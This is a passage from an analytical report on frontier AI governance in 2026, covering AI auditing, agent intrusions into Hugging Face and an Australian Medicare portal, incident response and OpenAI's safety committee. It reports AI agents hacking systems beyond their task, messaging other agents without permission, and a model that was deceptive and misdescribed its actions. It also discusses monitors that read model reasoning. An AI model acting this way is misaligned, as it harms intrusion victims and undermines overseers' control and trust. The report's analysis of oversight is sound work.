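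Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose to turn these private arrangements into a profession with common rules. They point out that developers now grant access through individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. Every audit would carry one of four assurance levels, so that readers knew how much weight to give it. Auditors would rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out any significant deception by the company at the highest.

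The first level matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to soon reach the second level, where auditors would see more private information, take less on trust and examine the whole company instead of a single model. Nobody can yet deliver the third and fourth levels. Auditors might need staff interviews, governance documents and records of how compute is allocated, so such an audit could check a developer's claims about its safety resources. OpenAI's rule about employee conversations would hinder this check because it makes some findings depend on the company's confirmation.

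To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A nonprofit body, modelled on the one that oversees company accountants in the United States, would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

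The waiting periods would keep some people out of auditing in a field that has few experts. Former employees of a developer know where its problems are likely to be, but they could not audit it straight away, and a young researcher might refuse an auditing job that delayed a later move to a developer. Accreditation could also become a checklist exercise, as the paper acknowledges. The proposal itself warrants some caution, because its many contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which could gain work from an auditing requirement. The contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

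Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. For instance, developers could pay into a common fund that an independent body would use to hire evaluators. Evaluators could then write a harsh report without losing future fees. However, developers would lose their say over who enters their buildings, and would probably demand strict security checks in exchange. Somebody would also have to keep the fund's managers independent of the companies that paid into it.

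The form of payment also matters, particularly for a developer's own risk evaluators, who may receive part of their pay in shares. If an evaluator holds $3 million of shares and her report would delay a launch and reduce the share price by 4%, filing it would cost her $120,000. A fixed cash salary, like the flat wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, would remove that cost.

A large developer could afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. Replacing $1 million of shares a year for each of ten evaluators would cost $10 million a year, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute every four hours in the second quarter of 2026, by Gan's figures. Recruitment would be harder, because people join AI companies partly in the hope that their shares will multiply in value, and a developer may be unwilling to match that potential gain in cash. A fixed salary also would not protect an evaluator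 whose contract comes up for renewal every year. A longer contract that the developer could not cancel would do more to protect her independence, but the developer would have to keep her even if she turned out to be bad at the job.

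## Responding to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had already detected and announced the attack by the time OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. In August, OpenAI discovered that another agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, and it took about four weeks to tell the government. Anthropic looked for similar incidents involving its own agents and found some. An outside evaluator may have weeks to examine a model, but in these cases the developer needed people who could spot problems within hours and had the authority to stop the work.

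### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, that one of its teams had seen an agent in late May using the internet without permission and trading messages with agents that should have been working alone. The managers who led the response in early July did not know how significant those messages were.

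An automatic security alert followed on 27 June. According to the technical report that OpenAI released with the post, responders traced the alert to an evaluation of its models' hacking skills, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Responders found evidence that someone had gained unauthorised administrator control of the service, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

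Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and on 16 July announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

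The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses that OpenAI took a week to realise what its models had done, and realised only after the victim, Hugging Face, had gone public. That order of events is right. OpenAI's own monitoring did raise an alert on 19 July, but it concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI. Nobody at the company seems to have noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

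OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read the reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it did not run them on these evaluations, where they might have detected the incident. It claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but probably generous, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert would also have achieved little if the on-call staff had again advised against stopping.

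### The authority to stop a run

OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June, or who could have overruled them. Their decision may have been an honest misjudgement. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so commercial pressure is not an obvious explanation. However, the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a commercial product.

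Stopping a run is hard even without a launch date. Suppose stopping costs $50,000 in compute and delay, and letting a real attack continue would cost the company $10 million. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.5%. An engineer who stops runs at that threshold will be wrong 199 times out of 200, and may become known as a nuisance long before stopping a real attack.

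OpenAI's new rule removes some of that pressure. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so engineers now have to justify continuing rather than stopping. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdowns for when nobody answers, and it has promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. The restart rules are at least as important as the stopping rules, since OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July only two days after discovering the compromised service.

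Responders also have to know which models and evaluations are running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version. In late August it was still developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company.

### Six days for outside investigators

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report. It was 91 pages long by Fortune's (2026) count, more than twice the length of OpenAI's. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them more complete data after they had pointed out gaps. They spent six days on site in all.

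They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. The access was generous, but three people could not read that much material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

METR's remit did not include OpenAI's response. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning in May, and also excluded its own investigation and planned remedies. METR therefore had no mandate to find out why the May warning had not reached the right managers, or whether the on-call staff in June had been too few or too deferential. The public knows only what OpenAI has chosen to disclose about those decisions. The security firm CrowdStrike also worked on the response, but as an expert assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, an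 arrangement that can keep findings confidential.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the version METR gave the company privately. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes the removal. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

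METR's investigators worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this worry influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

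### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data but, according to OpenAI, no patient records. The minister responsible tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* bases its timeline on them and dates the breach to 19 June, because it was already that morning in Australia.

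OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am local time, and staff found it in a routine check a day and a half later.

The Australian government was not especially quick either. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, took the portal offline that evening and rated the incident low-impact. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September. But the agency could not have started earlier. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who had answered the US senators in 2024, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never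 have come to light without the email.

Kwon apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff chose the inbox because they had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

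### When to tell the victim

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI knew, and it waited four weeks.

Two cases cannot establish that self-interest made the difference. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about the behaviour of its agents, so Services Australia may have waited only because there were many others to notify. Still, a company preparing to sell shares to the public has an incentive to keep an embarrassing incident private for longer, and it also decides when it knows enough to disclose the incident.

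OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a good reason to delay a public announcement, which might be wrong or alert other attackers to an open weakness, but a poor reason to delay a private warning, because the victim has its own server logs and can fix the problem. Services Australia took five days to confirm the vulnerability after receiving the email. Kwon conceded the point and said that OpenAI now notifies those affected before it fully understands what happened. The company told the government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

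Victims may want secrecy too. On 18 September, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. If developers had to inform only the victim, public disclosure would often depend on two organisations that both preferred silence.

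OpenAI began publishing regular incident reports that same month, starting with six cases. The Medicare breach was not among them, although the company had privately reported it a week earlier. An Australian ministerial aide, summarising press coverage, wrote that OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. However, OpenAI judges whether a case is ready, which weakens the limits. The aide's summary also includes no limit for cases that need a major investigation.

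The number of incidents a company publishes also depends on how hard it looks for them. OpenAI is reviewing tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A developer that kept or read fewer records would have fewer incidents to report and would look better as a result. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

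### What the companies paused

Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar cites Anthropic's account that the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

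OpenAI and Anthropic paused different kinds of work. Many of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, which takes place in artificial settings called environments. OpenAI's posts and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe most of the pauses below.

| Developer and date | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | All changes to the environments used in its main training | Anthropic lifted the freeze after about a month |
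| OpenAI, 25 July | All training and inference for the research model behind most of the attack, and for models derived from it | OpenAI isolated the model's files in restricted storage |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Both had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Most training resumed after several weeks, but some environments were still paused on 31 August |
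| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and inference with tool use, broadly defined, for its most capable models | OpenAI made resumption conditional on additional safeguards |

The pauses in July and August delayed future models but did not take a product away from customers. OpenAI called the cost significant but gave no figure. The September pause was broader, and OpenAI also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders cannot easily judge a pause's cost because they do not know what the company had scheduled for those weeks. A two-week halt is expensive just before a large training run but costs very little during a planned gap.

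Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents this as a new measure, but Anthropic dates the effort to early April, well before it knew about the incidents. The company was worried about its growing use of AI agents and about attackers who might try to steal Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

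This was a substantial commercial sacrifice, and no public scandal forced it. It did not prevent the incidents. Anthropic concedes that the work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The 150 engineers strengthened the parts of the company that managers were already worried about, and these did not include evaluations, where the incidents occurred.

### Whether the companies had enough capacity

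Once OpenAI and Anthropic recognised an emergency, they found people and chips quickly. In October, OpenAI was using around 7,000 dedicated chips to review about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. That is about $3 per chip per hour, so salaries can account for little of the cost. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, all 7,000 need roughly 0.01 gigawatts, or about 0.5% of the capacity OpenAI had in 2025. The daily cost is around 1% of OpenAI's daily revenue in 2025, based on figures Friar published.

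A company of this size can divert that many chips and engineers from its commercial work fairly easily. Pausing a training run also frees the chips it was using, although OpenAI has not said where the 7,000 chips came from. On this evidence, a developer could argue that it can draw on its ordinary business in an emergency, and that keeping thousands of chips and dozens of engineers idle would be a waste.

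Managers borrow staff and chips only after somebody has recognised an emergency. Evidence of the Medicare breach sat in OpenAI's records for about eight weeks before anyone noticed it. Anthropic comes closest to admitting that its permanent capacity was too small. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and problems that needed a human decision were accumulating faster than staff could handle them.

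A simple model shows how much spare capacity a fast response requires. Suppose alerts arrive at random, *λ* a day on average, and a team deals with them one at a time at an average rate of *μ* a day. In the standard model of a queue, the average time from an alert to its resolution is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*) days.

A team that receives eight alerts a day and can handle ten is busy 80% of the time and takes half a day on average to answer each alert. To cut that average to 30 minutes, the team must be able to handle 56 alerts a day, which would leave it idle about 86% of the time. A manager looking for savings would probably cut such a team first. Transferring 150 engineers a month later does not help with an alert that needs an answer within half an hour.

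However, more staff might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. People at OpenAI saw the agents misbehaving in May and looked into the alert in June. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about training environments as false alarms. These could be failures of judgement, communication or authority, or the result of too few people handling too many alerts.

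The companies' internal records could settle much of this. The most useful would show how many alerts each responder handled in June and how long they spent on the one from 27 June. If the on-call staff studied it for hours on a quiet day, the problem was probably their judgement or their instructions, but if they had forty other alerts, OpenAI needed more staff. It would also help to know whether anyone asked before July to run the AI monitors on evaluations, and whether a manager refused because of the compute required.

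OpenAI's new monitoring uses a significant amount of compute, about 20% extra during development according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The article also calls this a fifth of a cluster, but 20 units added to 100 are only a sixth of the total.

Monitoring on this scale makes the one figure OpenAI has given harder to interpret. Kwon told the Australian hearing that the proportion of OpenAI's total compute used to improve alignment had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage". This is the closest the company has come to answering the senators' 2024 question, though it is much vaguer than Anthropic's 6%. If the figure includes the new monitors, they could account for a large part of it, and alignment researchers might have few more chips than before. If it excludes them, OpenAI has moved a lot of compute to safety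 research since the summer. Either way, the increase came after the incidents, which suggests that OpenAI now considers the earlier amount too low.

Evidence from later incidents is hard to interpret. OpenAI notified New South Wales within 48 hours, far faster than it gave notice about Medicare, but by then it was under intense scrutiny and had assigned thousands of chips to the search. An unannounced drill in an ordinary month would be a fairer test. An embedded evaluator could simulate a harmless attack and record how long staff took to notice it, who had the authority to stop the run, and whether they used that authority.

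## OpenAI's safety committee and its nonprofit parent

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee that can block the release of a model even when the company's own rules would allow it. The committee's chair has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice. But its members are part-time directors, and most also sit on the board of the business. They do not set the budget for safety research or decide when testing begins.

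### From Altman's membership to Kolter's chairmanship

OpenAI's board created the safety committee in May 2024, the month the company closed its Superalignment team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he was helping to review safety practices he was responsible for. After its first review, which took 90 days, the group recommended that the board make the committee more independent.

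OpenAI's board restructured the safety committee in September 2024. Sam Altman left the committee but remained on the board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Peters, a reporter at The Verge, listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Company leaders would brief the four on safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

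By then OpenAI wanted a corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities, and they pressed the company to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI then agreed to do so and to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter.

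### The attorneys general's terms

Delaware and California published their conditions for OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit holds a special class of shares that gives its board the sole power to appoint the directors of the business, and the power to remove them. Both organisations share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

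On most questions, the directors of OpenAI's business may weigh the company's mission against shareholders' interests, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission. The California agreement directly addresses the conflict of interest by excluding "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" from those decisions.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models, and it can require changes "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". A contract with the business must also give it an effective right of approval over actions related to safety and security. OpenAI had to send that contract to California's attorney general but has not published it.

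Kolter may not sit on the board of the business, but he can observe all its meetings. He receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. What he learns this way depends on what management tells the directors. If managers miss the importance of a warning, as happened in May 2026, it is unlikely to reach Kolter through the directors.

The terms are harder to waive than OpenAI's old compute pledge. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement alone. It must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the agreement does not expressly let him veto the change. The nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds its special shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up. The campaign group Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive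 a sale of shares to the public.

### Two boards with nearly the same directors

When OpenAI restructured, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. The two boards could disagree only if some of these shared directors voted differently on each. California requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties. The business's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

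Both states also required OpenAI to have a second director serving only on the nonprofit's board within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both the nonprofit's and the business's boards. Not For Private Gain points out that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. In September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked there from 2017 to 2021. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, and would attend the business's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. His appointment appears to meet the states' requirement.

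If its other members have not changed, the committee now has five, three of whom are also directors of the business. The rule that safety decisions must serve only the mission is supposed to make this overlap harmless. It probably helps, because a director can cite the rule to colleagues who complain about the cost of a delay, and a shareholder could not easily sue her for following it.

But the rule still lets directors act on the belief that humanity will be safer if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals. A director who sincerely believed this, like Redwood Research's "rushed reasonable developer", could approve a hurried release while considering only the mission. The rule also applies only to safety and security issues, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets that phrase. For example, management might move 1,000 chips from safety research to serving customers. The directors would have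 to ignore the revenue if they classed this as a safety decision, but not if they classed it as an ordinary budget decision.

The nonprofit also has money at stake. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put its share of the business at about 26%, worth $130 billion. Not For Private Gain put the stake's value at close to $200 billion by September 2026. If a postponed launch reduced the value of the business by 5%, the nonprofit would lose $10 billion on paper, ten times the $1 billion minimum it had promised for its first year of large-scale spending. Its directors are not supposed to let that loss affect a safety decision, but they may find it harder to ignore than an ordinary shareholder's loss because the money would pay for medical research and other good causes.

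### Stopping a release without controlling the resources

Most of the committee's power applies late in a model's development, after managers have decided how many people will look for dangers, how much compute they will have and when they will start. The agreements give the committee some influence over these choices but leave everyday decisions to the business.

| Resource | What the committee or the nonprofit can do | What management normally decides |
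|---|---|---|
| Compute | Withhold approval until the company runs a particular experiment | How many chips safety research receives |
| Testing time | Delay a release or ask for more data | When testing starts, which tests to run and the planned launch date |
| Staff | Obtain reasonable help from the business's employees, free of charge | Hiring, pay and who supervises the safety teams |
| Incident response | Require mitigation measures | What to monitor and who is on call |

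In the earlier example, testers take 60 days, on average, to find a hidden danger. If they have only a week, a committee that blocks every model in which they find such a danger will still approve the dangerous model in 89 cases out of 100. Three more weeks of testing would raise the chance of finding the danger from 11% to 37%. A committee with the power to delay a release can give testers that extra time, and Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI's committee has used its power this way. But delay helps much less if the company has nobody free to do the tests, or if the research needed would take years.

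The committee may have few staff of its own. The California agreement requires the business to lend the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that anyone worked full time supporting the committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part that "ensures safety". The remark may have been a loose answer to a question about research staff, but it is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee is supposed to be able to overrule the business on safety.

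In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety department under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety engineers would gain an earlier say in model development, product design and launches. That may help, since engineers can fix a problem more easily if they see it at the design stage. But the arrangement also makes Glaese responsible for both research and safety, so she may have to choose between her own research and safety projects when chips run short.

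The committee's clearest power, a veto over releases, could not have stopped that month's attack on Hugging Face, because the main model involved was not meant for release. The committee also oversees development, and on a broad reading of that role it could have demanded monitoring of the evaluations. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June.

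### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made its most visible decision to put safety before a launch on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and use it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

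GPT-6.1 Astra also carried on with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Yet it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult work instead of giving up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, since training a model to persist can also teach it to ignore limits. OpenAI planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep improving the underlying model, which might contribute to later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

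The public record does not establish who made the decision. The safety team found the problems and Jain explained them to the press, but this does not show that safety staff could have stopped the launch over management's objection. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the committee voted, asked for a delay or only heard about the decision afterwards.

Management appears to decide first under OpenAI's written procedure, although Delaware had called the safety committee a "critical decision maker". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 policy on severe risks, a group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published seven weeks after the shelving, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model held back to meet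 safety standards, but says only that such decisions "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it will give up a launch date when its tests go badly, but weaker evidence that anyone overruled a commercial interest. A manager who cared only about profit might have made the same decision. A coding assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product, and customers would have noticed. OpenAI also had a recent flagship on sale, GPT-6 Astra, and was under scrutiny after its training pauses and the summer's incidents. A stronger test would be whether OpenAI shelved a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

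The release of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month came closer to such a test. Astra was the first model to receive OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", which means that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the decision to release the model as the company's own and does not mention the committee. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development to strengthen safeguards, and it restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

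OpenAI's results showed improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. In tests designed to get around the models' safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after tempting targets outside its task in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, in its own simulations, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack software suppliers without authorisation. The two sets of tests measured different things, so both results could be right. A committee that saw only OpenAI's results would have had a more reassuring picture.

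OpenAI was also judging the model against a standard it had not finished. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework specified no safeguards for models rated Critical, and that OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, but rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September without having done so. In an earlier dispute over the framework, in February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes (Fortune, 2026). In both cases the company wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and interpreted the result.

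### When a rival releases a dangerous system

The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI set conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival's release. It must rigorously confirm that the release has happened and has changed the risks, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce that it is lowering them. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

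A respectable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, while legitimate customers still face refusals. But whether the safeguards achieve little depends on facts that are hard to establish. Suppose OpenAI's model stops 95% of attackers, a rival's equally capable model stops 50%, and every attacker tries both. OpenAI then considers lowering its figure to 60%.

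| Assumption about attackers | Attackers who succeed with OpenAI at 95% | Attackers who succeed with OpenAI at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who gets past OpenAI's safeguards would also get past the rival's | 50% | 50% |
| Success with one model is unrelated to success with the other | 52.5% | 70% |

Lowering the safeguards does no harm under the first assumption, but under the second, a third more attackers succeed. OpenAI would have to decide which assumption was closer to true while it was losing customers to a less restrictive product, and the word "meaningfully" gives it a lot of discretion.

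The condition that OpenAI must stay safer than the rival also sets no fixed minimum. If every developer adopted the same clause, the others could all lower their safety standards to just above those of the least careful one. Public announcement is a better protection because it would expose OpenAI to criticism before many other developers followed. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause.

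As another protection, the attorneys general's terms let the committee halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it, so the committee could reject a model that qualified only under lowered requirements. The mission-only rule would forbid members to approve the model for the sake of market share, but they could still approve it if they believed that losing ground to a careless rival would be worse for humanity.

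### Judgements of the committee's independence

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, defended the 2025 settlement as a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Kolter, however, said in an interview reported in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He would not say then whether the committee had ever used those powers, because its proceedings were confidential.

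Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026 partly counters this. He said that besides the two formal requests for delay, the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed models, and that he had met no pushback.

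That is the best public evidence that the committee does something. It would be stronger if it included the names of the models, the length of the delays and the reasons for them. The absence of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee or that it asks only for delays they can easily accept.

Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring a major loss for the public and the mission-only rule the most important concession in it. Its September audit rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, but "potentially noncompliant" on the mission-only rule and on resources for the nonprofit. The rating on the mission-only rule rests mainly on the Hugging Face incident, which shows that OpenAI handled a risk badly but not that anyone put shareholders first.

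Christiano's appointment is a point in the committee's favour. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Few companies appoint a director who says this in public. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour they can verify from outside. The committee's proceedings are confidential, which makes such verification difficult.

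On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he blamed on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

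The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the suit names both the nonprofit and the business. Bonta could therefore seek the committee's records, including anything it received about the warnings before the attack. He has already accused OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

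## Anthropic's trust, founder votes and changed scaling policy

A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, the company's founders control most other shareholder votes, and a written policy describes how the company will handle dangerous models. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no nonprofit parent that can halt a release. The policy once committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, nine months before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic made pausing depend on the size of its lead over competitors.

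### The trustees and their four seats

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help keep the company to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust is designed to have five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and are experts in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They serve one-year terms so that their fellow trustees can reassess them often, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

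Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, a majority of one. thezvi, who reviewed Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus at length, cautions that one of the four seats is "trickier" than the others. Without that seat, the trust would lose its majority.

The trustees cannot dismiss anyone who works at Anthropic. A company spokesperson confirmed this in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus. The trust gives advice but does not run the company day to day or set its strategy, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

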